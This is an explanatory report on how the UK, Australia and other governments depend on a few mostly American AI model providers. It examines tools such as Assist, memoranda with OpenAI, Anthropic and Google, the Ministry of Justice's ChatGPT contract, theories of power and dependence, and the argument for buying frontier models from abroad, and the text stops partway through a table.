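# Governments' dependence on a few foreign AI providers and the balance of power

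## How governments came to depend on a few foreign AI models

Since about 2023, civil servants in many countries have used large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft, summarise and search. Few governments train such models themselves. Most buy access from a model provider, a company that trains a model and controls the terms on which others use it, and the leading providers are American. The United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand are buying states, meaning their public bodies use models from providers in another country. Each provider is subject to a home government, the one with legal authority over it, and for most providers this is the United States government. Routine paperwork in London or Canberra is therefore done partly with systems that a Californian company can change or withdraw and that American law can restrict.

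People who study this dependence disagree about whether it is a problem and, if so, why. Some think a state should buy the best models, wherever they come from. Others want models that no foreign power can switch off. Still others worry less about the providers' nationality than about how few there are.

### From the screen to the chip

A press officer in a British ministry who wants a first draft of a campaign plan can use Assist, a chatbot built for government communications staff by the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. About 6,500 of these staff had access in October 2025. The Cabinet Office describes the route a request takes in *Assist*, the tool's official public transparency record.

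The request starts in Connect, a web application for communications staff across government. Connect sends it to a second program, which adds standing instructions about government communications. If she has switched the feature on, this program also searches a small library of official handbooks, on subjects such as behaviour change and accessible writing, and attaches relevant passages so that the reply can draw on them as well as on the model's training. The request and these additions then go to Bedrock, a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from several providers. In October 2025 the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Claude writes a reply, which returns to her screen by the same route.

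| Layer | Who holds it in the case of Assist | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The Cabinet Office, with four outside software suppliers | Rewrite the instructions, choose another model, close the tool |
| Cloud host | Amazon | Set prices, pick which models to offer, suspend an account |
| Model | Anthropic | Change or retire versions, set rules of use, refuse customers |
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia and Amazon; TSMC of Taiwan as manufacturer | Decide who gets scarce supply, within US export controls (legal limits on supplying technology abroad) |

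The British government has firm control over the application. It has published the source code, and it chose the model after a "colosseum style" contest between Claude 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team said its priority was quality against cost. All three models were American, and the Cabinet Office does not list the provider's country among its reasons for the choice. The government has much less control over what the application runs on. The department states in the record that it had no part in training the model.

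A country that brings the upper layers under domestic control may still depend on foreign companies for the lower ones. Many companies now market their products as AI sovereignty. The term has several definitions; here it means a state's capacity to decide for itself how to build, run and use the AI it relies on. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports on a survey of that market, which found that few of the smaller firms outside the United States offer anything fully domestic. Most still need Nvidia's chips, a partnership with an American cloud company or a model from abroad.

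A company can control a government's access to an AI model without seeing the data officials enter. According to the Cabinet Office, all processing for Assist stays within AWS, and Anthropic never receives what officials type, because Amazon keeps the model in what the department calls an "escrow account". Amazon is not allowed to use the text to train models. Anthropic could still stop supplying Claude to the British press officers who use Assist.

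### Closed models, open weights and who makes them

Claude is a closed model. Anthropic does not release its parameters, the billions of numbers set in training that determine what the model produces. It sells only access to the model over the internet, through its own servers or a partner's. Customers send text and get text back. They get improvements without doing any work, but they have no copy to run if the service ends.

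The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it without the maker's servers. The maker cannot recall those copies. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), by a data scientist at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, discusses this option. A department that hosts its own model must find the chips, engineers and security staff, and it will fall behind unless someone keeps publishing better models. If it runs the model on a rented American cloud, the cloud provider can still cut off access, even though the model's maker cannot.

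In late 2026 the strongest models on public sale are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. These are frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and all three American companies keep their best ones closed. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant inside its Office programs that has relied largely on OpenAI's models. SpaceXAI, also American, makes Grok. The best open-weight models come from China, where the main providers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and they trail the leading American models by some months. Europe's best-known provider is Mistral, in Paris, which publishes the weights of many of its models.

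On technical grounds alone, a government that wanted a capable model nobody could take away would seriously consider Chinese open-weight models. At least two British departments have not adopted them. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, told the Conservative MP Ben Spencer on 26 November that it uses no open-weight model from a developer based in China (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The Foreign Office said only that it does not make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms, in a reply dated 2 December (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026). Neither department explained why, though security concerns are an obvious possibility.

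### How Britain got here

The UK government adopted AI quickly. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that government did not yet use AI widely, although 70% of the bodies that answered its survey were piloting or planning it. By 2026 every department used AI and 63% had a formal AI strategy, up from 35% the year before, according to *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* on the trade site Compare the Cloud.

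Much of this growth came through existing channels. At first civil servants had no approved chatbot for sensitive work, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. Government engineers responded by building Redbox, an in-house tool. It was British software, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's published record, *Redbox*, describes its purpose as providing access to "Microsoft/OpenAI models". The government has since retired it. Meanwhile, Microsoft added Copilot to the Office subscriptions that departments already held, for roughly 6% more, according to Bowie's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026). An increase of that size looks more like a licence renewal than a decision about national dependence. Bowie also found that actual use was patchy, so a licence is poor evidence that anyone relies on the tool.

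The government's other main effort was Humphrey, a suite of tools for officials. It bought the models for these tools on a pay-as-you-go basis through existing cloud contracts, which 95% of public bodies were already paying for in some form by 2023/24, according to figures in The Next Web (2026). The buyers argue that this lets them swap one model for another as better ones appear. News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, an archived copy of a Guardian report, includes both this argument and one critic's objection that the government cannot regulate these companies properly while "baking them into its inner workings". Easy swapping reduces reliance on any one company but does little to reduce reliance on the companies as a group.

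By 2026, officials were using AI tools in some of the central work of the state. Those who draft legislation use AI most commonly to check and critique their drafts, according to a May 2026 ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Cabinet Office*, 2026). The Department for Education steers staff to Copilot Chat and also approves the use of Claude, according to a June 2026 answer on the same site (*Department for Education*, 2026).

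The clearest figure on where the models come from is for the Cabinet Office, where ten of eleven AI tools rely on American models, according to a freedom-of-information response reported by Computer Weekly in November 2026. That count doesn't show how many people use each tool or how badly they would miss it. The department withheld its continuity plans for keeping work going when a supplier fails, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are. The only hint is in the public record for Assist, where the Cabinet Office lists risks from inaccurate output, staff attitudes to cyber security and excessive reliance on technical fixes, but not the loss of access to Claude. The department may deal with that risk elsewhere.

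Nobody can extend the figure to the whole of government. After the Computer Weekly report, a minister told Parliament that no central record of models exists. Another minister, Ian Murray, had already said in an answer on 24 February 2026 that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" for counting every AI tool in use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found through a freedom-of-information request that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

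Britain does have the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which the Cabinet Office published the record for Assist. Murray described the standard as mandatory for departments by policy, though not by law. It is enforced through funding, since a team seeking money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. Readers have to look up the records one tool at a time, so a minister could not use them to find out quickly which services would stop if a particular provider stopped.

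### Elsewhere

Other governments buy from the same few providers, in smaller quantities. Australian federal bodies paid for at least six suites of AI tools in August 2026, according to iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*. The Digital Transformation Agency had only nine Claude users, in a pilot that also covered Gemini. The Parliamentary Budget Office had five licences, which it kept away from its own data and systems, and the fisheries authority also had five. Anthropic had larger, publicly reported contracts with bodies including the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The federal government also runs a shared platform, GovAI, and added models from Google, Nvidia and others to it in July 2026, as iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports. Like the Assist program, GovAI puts a public body between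 officials and providers, and it lets the government change suppliers in one place.

In November 2025, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation listed five approved tools in its reply *Approved AI tools use policies and risk assessments* (2025): Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Gemini and Napkin AI. Four American technology companies supply four of the five. Irish departments allow certain tools but forbid civil servants to use them to generate answers for members of parliament or the press, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026).

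These figures cannot be used to rank governments against each other, because Australia's are for licences, New Zealand's are for approvals and the Cabinet Office's are for tools. A licence in a pilot kept away from all official data also creates almost no dependence. The figures are better evidence of who the suppliers are than of how much any government depends on them.

### Drafting aids and tools that feed decisions

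Most uses so far help people write. The Cabinet Office says Assist is "not a decision-making tool" and makes users responsible for what they do with its output. Australia's Department of Social Services goes further. In its published statement, it rules out AI that deals directly with the public or significantly affects individuals, and promises that a human will check every output, according to *Department of Social Services* on APS AI Tracker, a website that uses Claude to summarise changes in such statements.

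When a drafting aid fails, its users mostly lose time. Assist's users report saving around three hours a week on average. If all 6,500 people with access saved that much, which is surely an overestimate, government communications staff would lose some 19,500 hours a week without the tool. That loss would matter, but they could still put out press releases.

Benefits, asylum and justice are different because an error there affects a person who may not know that a model was involved in their case. The British transparency standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to an answer of 13 February 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Ministers want AI in these fields, and the prime minister's AI Exemplars, a programme of showcase projects, include justice and probation, and migration and borders, according to Murray's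 answer in Parallel Parliament. A project in one of these fields may not affect any decisions, and the list of fields doesn't show which projects do.

The boundary is also easier to draw in a policy than to keep in an office. For example, a model might condense a long asylum interview for a caseworker, who still makes the decision. But if the summary omits the date on which the applicant's brother was arrested, the caseworker may never look for it and may refuse the claim as a result. A label such as "not for decisions" therefore helps only if officials have time to check the summary. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti raised a similar concern in the report that News Sniffer archived, where she urged caution over Humphrey and recalled Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon had no power to prosecute anyone, but people took its faulty figures as true, and courts convicted innocent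 branch operators.

The distinction affects how much disruption a government would face if it lost access to a model. A ministry can manage for a week without a drafting aid, but a benefits office that has reorganised its casework around a model's summaries, and moved staff elsewhere because of the time saved, would have a backlog within days.

### Dependence as a form of power

Such dependence matters politically because it can give someone leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold something it needs. The American sociologist Richard Emerson put the relation in its plainest form in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962): A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. As an equation,

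*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

The more B values what a supplier, A, provides, the more B depends on A. That dependence shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere. A's power here means how much of B's resistance A could overcome, so A can have a lot of power without ever making a threat.

The same rule applies to providers, which need revenue, permission to operate and sites for data centres from states. A fisheries authority gains no influence over Anthropic by buying five licences, but a government that bought them for its whole national administration might. Emerson set out four ways in which a lopsided relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can come to want the good less, find other sources of it, or join with others in its position so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives to them. The stronger party can also come to place more value on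 what the weaker one offers. Most policies that governments now propose for AI are versions of one of these.

Emerson's rule also separates a provider's leverage from that of its home government. If the Cabinet Office could replace Claude with GPT in a week, Anthropic would have little leverage over it, but the US government would have as much as before, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to American law. To reduce the US government's leverage, the Cabinet Office would need alternatives outside American control, such as an open-weight model on the state's own machines, and even those machines probably contain American-designed chips. Departments that don't use Chinese models, however good their reasons, have fewer such alternatives.

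*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government comes to hold power over a network that private companies run. They argue that global networks in finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what flows through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their leading example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

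Both mechanisms could affect the press officer's request. Her text passes through AWS, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data they control, even when it is stored abroad. The escrow arrangement that keeps Anthropic from reading her drafts would not protect them from a court order served on Amazon. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone has sought Assist's data this way, and most of it would be of little interest. Denial has a more recent precedent in the US restrictions of June 2026 on Anthropic's newest models, which a committee of MPs cited in a report the following month, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

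The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because Claude would be just as useful to a ministry if no other ministry used it. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks are on it, and a rival network with no members is useless however well it works. The number of frontier AI providers is small mainly because the models are expensive to train, so a government that finds a good enough substitute can switch without persuading anyone else to do the same.

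## What AI companies and governments have agreed

A government's agreements with an AI provider partly determine how quickly it could replace the provider and what it could do if the provider withdrew. Most of the agreements that make the news are memoranda of understanding, which state shared intentions and usually have no legal force. The contracts under which officials use the models get less attention. In Britain's best-documented case, the Ministry of Justice published its contract for ChatGPT with some of the most important pages blacked out.

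### Britain's memorandum with OpenAI

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a memorandum of about 500 words. Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). It has four sections and a closing disclaimer.

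In the first section, on shared beliefs, the two sides say they want "to build sovereign AI in the UK", which they explain as Britain continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology. This is a weaker idea of sovereignty than control over the AI a state relies on, because Britain could meet it even if every ministry ran on American models.

The only firm undertaking in the second section is that OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate to identify opportunities" to deploy advanced models in government and business. This "may include" work across departments on justice, defence and security, and education technology, as well as skills workshops and public engagement.

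OpenAI will work with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology "to identify potential routes" to meeting the government's existing infrastructure priorities. This may mean taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. The parties did not specify a sum, site or date.

The fourth section covers technical information. OpenAI already worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The parties may extend that work with a new information-sharing programme, joint safety research and safeguards that "uphold democratic values".

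Under the memorandum, OpenAI offers expertise, information about its models and perhaps investment. The government offers its attention and a public endorsement, which is valuable to a company selling to other governments. Neither side promises money. The memorandum doesn't cover data, how long the arrangement lasts or what happens if OpenAI withdraws a service. The parties describe it as voluntary, not legally binding and without prejudice to future procurement. OpenAI (2025) also listed "non-binding commitments to explore" in its announcement.

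By March 2026 DSIT had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to a freedom-of-information reply reported in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Valliance, an AI consultancy, made the request and used the reply to argue that government was slow to deliver. The reply covers only DSIT's trials under the memorandum. Government was already using OpenAI's models when Kyle signed it, in the Humphrey tools and in a chatbot that answers small businesses' questions about official rules. Departments could keep adopting the models through ordinary purchases, so the memorandum is a poor guide to how much Britain depends on OpenAI.

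### Anthropic and Google

Britain had signed a narrower agreement with Anthropic five months earlier. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides were to explore how AI could help citizens find government information and services online, with privacy among the guiding principles. They also intended to work on science, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Its disclaimer has almost the same wording as the one OpenAI later signed.

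This memorandum did lead to a product. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. That doesn't show that Anthropic got the work because of the memorandum, but a company that has spent months with officials on a problem is well placed when they decide to pay for a solution.

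DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which Google signed in December 2025, is the most definite of the three texts and runs for 36 months. British scientists "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools, including its weather and genome models, and the AI Security Institute gets priority technical access to its frontier models. The wording on public services is weaker. Google will "explore" a version of its Gemini model for departments and "seek to develop" one grounded in England's national curriculum.

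DSIT's memorandum with Google also includes terms that the OpenAI text lacks. The two parties agreed to handle any shared data under British data protection law and to process no personal data between them without a separate agreement. The memorandum creates no financial commitments and gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in future procurement competitions. Whether or not DSIT added these terms in response to the complaints about OpenAI, it needed only a few sentences to cover data and procurement.

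This text also involves the provider's home government, because in it Google commits to supporting the Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between Britain and the United States. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments aim to promote each other's AI exports, offering "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The wording treats both countries equally, but the United States has far more chips, data centers and models to sell.

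### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

In October 2025, the Ministry of Justice, which runs the courts, prisons and probation service in England and Wales, bought 2,500 staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for large organisations. The ministry signed a binding contract with CDW, a reseller that delivers the licence keys electronically, rather than with OpenAI. It bought through a framework, a set of terms negotiated in advance for many public buyers. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish this purchase from the memorandum. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice’s OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI*, for example, described the ministry's deal as a memorandum of understanding.

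The headline price was £6.75 million over two years. The Ministry of Justice's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services* commits it to spending only £844,175 in the first twelve months, or about £338 per licence. The larger sum is eight times as much because it assumes that the ministry quadruples the licences to 10,000 and keeps them all for two years at the same price. The award notice from the Ministry of Justice (2025) gives the value as "£1 to £6,753,400", which is accurate but easy to misread.

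The ministry can end the contract on three months' notice, but it cannot give that notice in the first year. Since the initial term was only a year, the ministry can use this right only if it extends the contract. It could also let the contract lapse after twelve months. It marked the appendix for a termination payment "Not used", so the form sets no fixed charge for leaving. Leaving would be easy financially, but replacing ChatGPT for staff would be harder. The ministry has partly prepared for that by also giving them Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Assistants*. Copilot has itself relied largely on OpenAI's models, though, so it would be a better fallback in a dispute over ChatGPT licences than in one that stopped OpenAI from supplying Britain at all.

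The data terms are stricter than anything in the memoranda. The supplier, CDW, may process personal data only on the ministry's written instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and needs written authorisation before it brings in another company to process the data. When the contract ends, the ministry chooses whether the data is deleted or returned. These terms bind CDW, but OpenAI runs the model. The ministry signed a separate data agreement with OpenAI and redacted all of it, along with the user licence and its own specification. In *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*, OpenAI makes a general promise that business customers own their data and that it stays confidential.

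The ministry was also the first customer for OpenAI's UK data residency, a guarantee about which country a company keeps data in. In the UK Government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, ministers spoke of "secure, sovereign servers". The guarantee is narrower than that phrase suggests. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes between storing a conversation and running the model on it, which is called inference. In autumn 2026 OpenAI offered British customers local storage of their chats, files and backups, but it guaranteed local inference only in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

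If a probation officer pastes in her notes on an offender and asks for a summary, OpenAI will store the conversation in Britain, but its standard terms allow it to process the text in another country. The ministry may have negotiated something stricter in the agreement it redacted. In the UAE, customers who want their data processed inside the country can use only two of OpenAI's models and cannot generate images.

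Storing data in Britain, known as data residency, does not put it beyond the CLOUD Act, as the competition researcher Megan Kirkwood pointed out in *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) also distinguished storage from jurisdiction. It presented data residency separately from Stargate UK, a plan with Nvidia and the British firm Nscale to run OpenAI's models on British computers for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". Data residency can still help a department meet data protection rules, which is the purpose OpenAI gives for it.

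A larger British purchase followed in 2026. Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, published an award notice titled *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot* for a $7.56 million, time-limited trial of ChatGPT Edu and other OpenAI products. Jisc wrote in the notice that it was still in advanced negotiations over the contract, so the final terms could differ.

### What other states give and get

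Outside Britain, some agreements are mainly about using models and others about building data centres. OpenAI runs the most visible programme, OpenAI for Countries, along with a companion scheme for schools and universities called Education for Countries.

Chile agreed to a memorandum with OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI and the science ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and advise start-ups, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). The memorandum isn't binding and "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". A joint team will work out the goals, and the two sides will decide later what each will provide. Chile has given up very little so far. It already had its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, and nothing announced prevents it from buying from other providers.

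The US Commerce Department supports the Chilean deal through its American AI Exports Program, which helps American AI companies win business abroad. OpenAI is an "anchor partner" in the programme. Washington has also promoted federal financing for such exports. For Chile, official backing may make the offer more dependable and bring financing that a company alone could not. However, the government supporting the deal also has the power to restrict OpenAI's exports.

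In other countries, the public gets the product directly. In May 2026, Malta agreed to give citizens who finish a course a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals. Estonia and Greece are among the countries with school programmes. The state gets training and cheap access for many people, while OpenAI gets users and a working relationship with ministries. A free year can also make the product harder to give up once it is no longer free.

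The Gulf deals involve much larger assets. OpenAI's agreement with the UAE covers data centres, which need land, electricity and many American chips, and OpenAI said it was made "in coordination with the U.S. government". Constantin reports that Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, signed four more deals with the company in November 2026, on subjects including permits and investments. Hosting data centres gives the emirates some leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI has also sought sites in richer democracies, and George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now runs its work with countries, has courted Canada for data centres.

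Anthropic's agreement with Australia, signed and published on 1 April (Australian Government, 2026), combines several of these exchanges. Anthropic will share technical knowledge with Australia's AI Safety Institute and follow the government's expectations for data centres. In return, it will take part in planning discussions about infrastructure in a country with energy and land. The agreement "is not intended to have legal effect", gives Anthropic no preference in procurement and leaves Australia free to deal with Anthropic's competitors.

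Under the agreement, Anthropic and the Australian public service will explore, among other things, "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The parties did not define those values, name anyone to test for them or provide a remedy if a model falls short. Australia has at least made the model's behaviour a topic for discussion, which few buyers of office software would do.

American public bodies have obtained better published terms than any of these buying states. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local bodies, with no minimum spend. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, also negotiated discounted prices from OpenAI for 27 months from October 2026. Both deals charge for use, so they are not directly comparable with the Ministry of Justice's price per licence. The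 American government is a much larger customer, with some 500 federal, state and local organisations already using Claude, and volume probably explains much of the discount.

### The terms side by side

The table covers five agreements that governments have published in full or in part. "No clause" means the parties left the matter out, and "unpublished" means the government withheld the relevant document.

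| Agreement | Legal force | Price | Data | Exit | Continuity of service | Say over model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Anthropic, February 2025 | None | No clause | Privacy as a guiding principle | No clause; voluntary | No clause | General reference to "societal values" |
| DSIT and OpenAI, July 2025 | None | No clause | No clause | No clause; voluntary | No clause | Possible joint work on safeguards |
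| DSIT and Google, December 2025 | None | No financial commitments | British data law; separate agreement for personal data | Lapses after 36 months; voluntary | No clause | Google to seek a Gemini grounded in the curriculum |
| Australian Government and Anthropic, April 2026 | None | No clause | No clause | No clause; voluntary | No clause | To explore "ensuring" democratic values |
| Ministry of Justice and CDW, October 2025 | Binding | £844,175 for 2,500 licences in year one | Written instructions; deletion or return at the end; OpenAI agreement unpublished | Three months' notice, but not in year one | No performance targets; user licence unpublished | Unpublished, if any |

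The gaps under continuity are unsurprising in the four memoranda, because nobody is supplying a service under them yet. The gaps matter more at the Ministry of Justice, where people use the product every day. The ministry marked both the appendix for performance indicators and step-in rights "Not used". Step-in rights let a customer take over a failing supplier's work, but they would be of little use here because the ministry could not run ChatGPT without OpenAI's model. The framework's standard terms also apply and may contain further protection.

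Commercial software licences commonly let the supplier suspend service if the customer breaks the rules or the law requires it. Outsiders cannot check whether the ministry's licence allows this. OpenAI could not lawfully keep even a firm promise of continuity if the US government prohibited the supply. A British court could then award the ministry compensation at most.

### The dispute over transparency

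The OpenAI memorandum drew criticism within days. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. She asked which public data OpenAI could use for training and whether that data would stay in Britain. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and public services, feared the government was giving the company a route to a "treasure trove of public data". Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, thought it was "just crazy" to sign such a memorandum at all.

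DSIT replied that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets" and that any purchase would have to go through the usual processes. Supporters quoted in City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* saw the partnership as a sensible early step in a strategy still taking shape.

The critics were right that the memorandum is vague, and OpenAI came close to saying so when describing it. Their criticism about data was weaker, because the text doesn't entitle OpenAI to any, and DSIT's reply is consistent with that. But the text has no safeguard against sharing data later, so Onwurah's request for a public assurance was reasonable.

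In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, Kirkwood (2025) is more concerned about how companies get into government. Kirkwood discusses an agreement from the same month under which Google Cloud was to train civil servants for free. A government source had told the Guardian that the agreement did not go to public tender because "no money was changing hands". A supplier can therefore enter government without a competition by offering free help, even if departments later have to hold one before they pay for anything.

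She later argued that OpenAI had promoted AI in public services and then in effect put itself ahead of other suppliers to sell it. The Ministry of Justice's papers support her only in part. They describe the purchase as a "mini competition" under the framework, with bids due on 8 September 2025 and an award on 25 September. They also record that a pilot of the winning product was already in place and that no further work was needed to introduce it. A supplier has an advantage over its competitors if staff have already tried its product, whether or not it has signed a memorandum. The published papers don't name the losing bidders or show whether they offered a different model.

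Tim Flagg, who runs the British AI trade association UKAI, complained to the Guardian of a "huge imbalance" between the few global firms that Downing Street listens to and the thousands of other businesses in the industry. UKAI's members would gain from a change of policy, but so would officials who wanted more suppliers to choose from.

Ministers and OpenAI respond mainly by citing the benefits. David Lammy, then justice secretary, described probation officers spending less time on forms and more with offenders, and OpenAI cited a successful pilot in which staff saved time on routine tasks. City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* linked the purchase to a saving of 240,000 staff days a year. The government's announcement gave that figure as an estimate for AI across the whole ministry, including a transcription tool the ministry built itself, so ChatGPT's share must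 be smaller.

Most of this argument has been about the memorandum, which is public in full and not binding. The ministry's contract is binding, but the public can work out only what each licence cost, not when OpenAI may suspend the service. Commercial confidentiality is a fair reason to withhold some terms, such as a negotiated discount, but a weaker reason to withhold the conditions under which OpenAI could cut off a tool that 2,500 justice ministry staff use.

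## The case for buying the best models from abroad

A government that dislikes the terms AI companies offer can try to depend on them less, or it can bargain for better terms. Some people recommend bargaining. They expect most states to rely on foreign AI for years, and they think a state would lose more by going without the best models than by depending on another country for them.

The fullest statement of this view is the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). The former British prime minister's institute works in at least 45 countries, and much of its money comes from Larry Ellison, founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle. Ellison gave it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025), which drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff. Some of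 them said they acted as a "sales engine" for Oracle. The institute replies that Ellison is one of many major funders, and its chief policy strategist said there was "no conflict of interest", according to the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also thanks staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice. The institute's funding doesn't make its argument wrong, but cloud companies make money when governments rent computing, so readers have reason to look for gaps in the argument.

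*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case. Its publishers are two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Both take money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the report includes a statement that no donation influenced its findings. Anton Leicht and Ren Ito have also shaped the case for buying abroad. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has advised importing countries and co-written a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies. Ito is a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

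### The argument

Advocates of buying abroad start from the view that good AI makes a state more capable. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* goes further and argues that middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry to match that of the US or China, probably need the very best models. Their companies compete with foreign rivals that have those models, and their security agencies face attackers who have stolen a strong model, bypassed the safeguards on one or downloaded one that is nearly as good.

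A government's civil servants must also cope with what the public and businesses produce with AI. Suppose a planning office that used to receive forty objections to a new road now receives four thousand, each with its own legal argument. Staff working at the old speed would never finish reading them, and a weak model might miss the one objection that could stop the road in court.

The Tony Blair Institute sets a lower standard. It wants governments to have access to frontier models but thinks smaller open-weight models, adapted to local languages and laws, can do much of the work. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) also emphasize use, arguing that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The institute's standard looks sufficient for the drafting and searching that most officials now do with AI. Leicht's case for having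 the best models rests more on what AI may do later, and he has himself suggested a reason to doubt it. He told Reed (2026) in an interview that a few months' lead in discovering a new material might hardly matter if a factory takes two years to make anything from it.

Few states could build a frontier model. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to figures in the institute's paper, and some 160 countries have no specialised AI data centre. Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years and about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips to build a competitive model. He expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a group that waited two years would pay around $900 billion.

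Leicht thinks cheaper national projects can do harm. A government that has put a few hundred million into a domestic company may keep waiting for it to catch up, because admitting failure would be embarrassing. It may also push its departments to use the company's weaker product. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings logging in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone each other.

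A state that owned its model would still depend on others for chips, minerals, network equipment and skilled people. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could control all of these. Even the United States imports nearly all its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. They therefore treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree, with countries having more or less capacity to make their own decisions.

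This is a good argument against trying to own everything, but few governments propose that. It doesn't establish how much a state should own, and everyone in this camp wants some AI capacity at home. The institute recommends enough domestic computing to run models, though not to train frontier ones, so that hospitals, courts and border posts could keep working through an outage or an export dispute. It recommends that states buy the rest from abroad and focus on negotiating the terms.

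### What to bargain for

The institute wants governments to sign multi-year agreements with the leading providers. These would reserve computing capacity for priority services, hold prices steady and give the state a right to audit. They would also include "non-interruption clauses", which are promises to keep the service running. None of the five British and Australian agreements compared earlier has such a clause in its published text. The institute suggests that neighbouring or allied states could negotiate as a bloc to get better terms.

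It also distinguishes two ways of depending on a supplier. A "maker" develops systems with the supplier or obtains some of its technology, while a "taker" adopts a finished product that it can barely inspect or change. DSIT is closer to a maker in its work with Anthropic on an assistant for GOV.UK, while the Ministry of Justice, with its ChatGPT licences, looks more like a taker.

Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions too fragile for a state to rely on, because young companies keep changing their prices and products. He proposes that governments negotiate national framework agreements that also protect private firms, with terms that address three risks.

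| Risk to the buyer | Leicht's comparison | His remedy |
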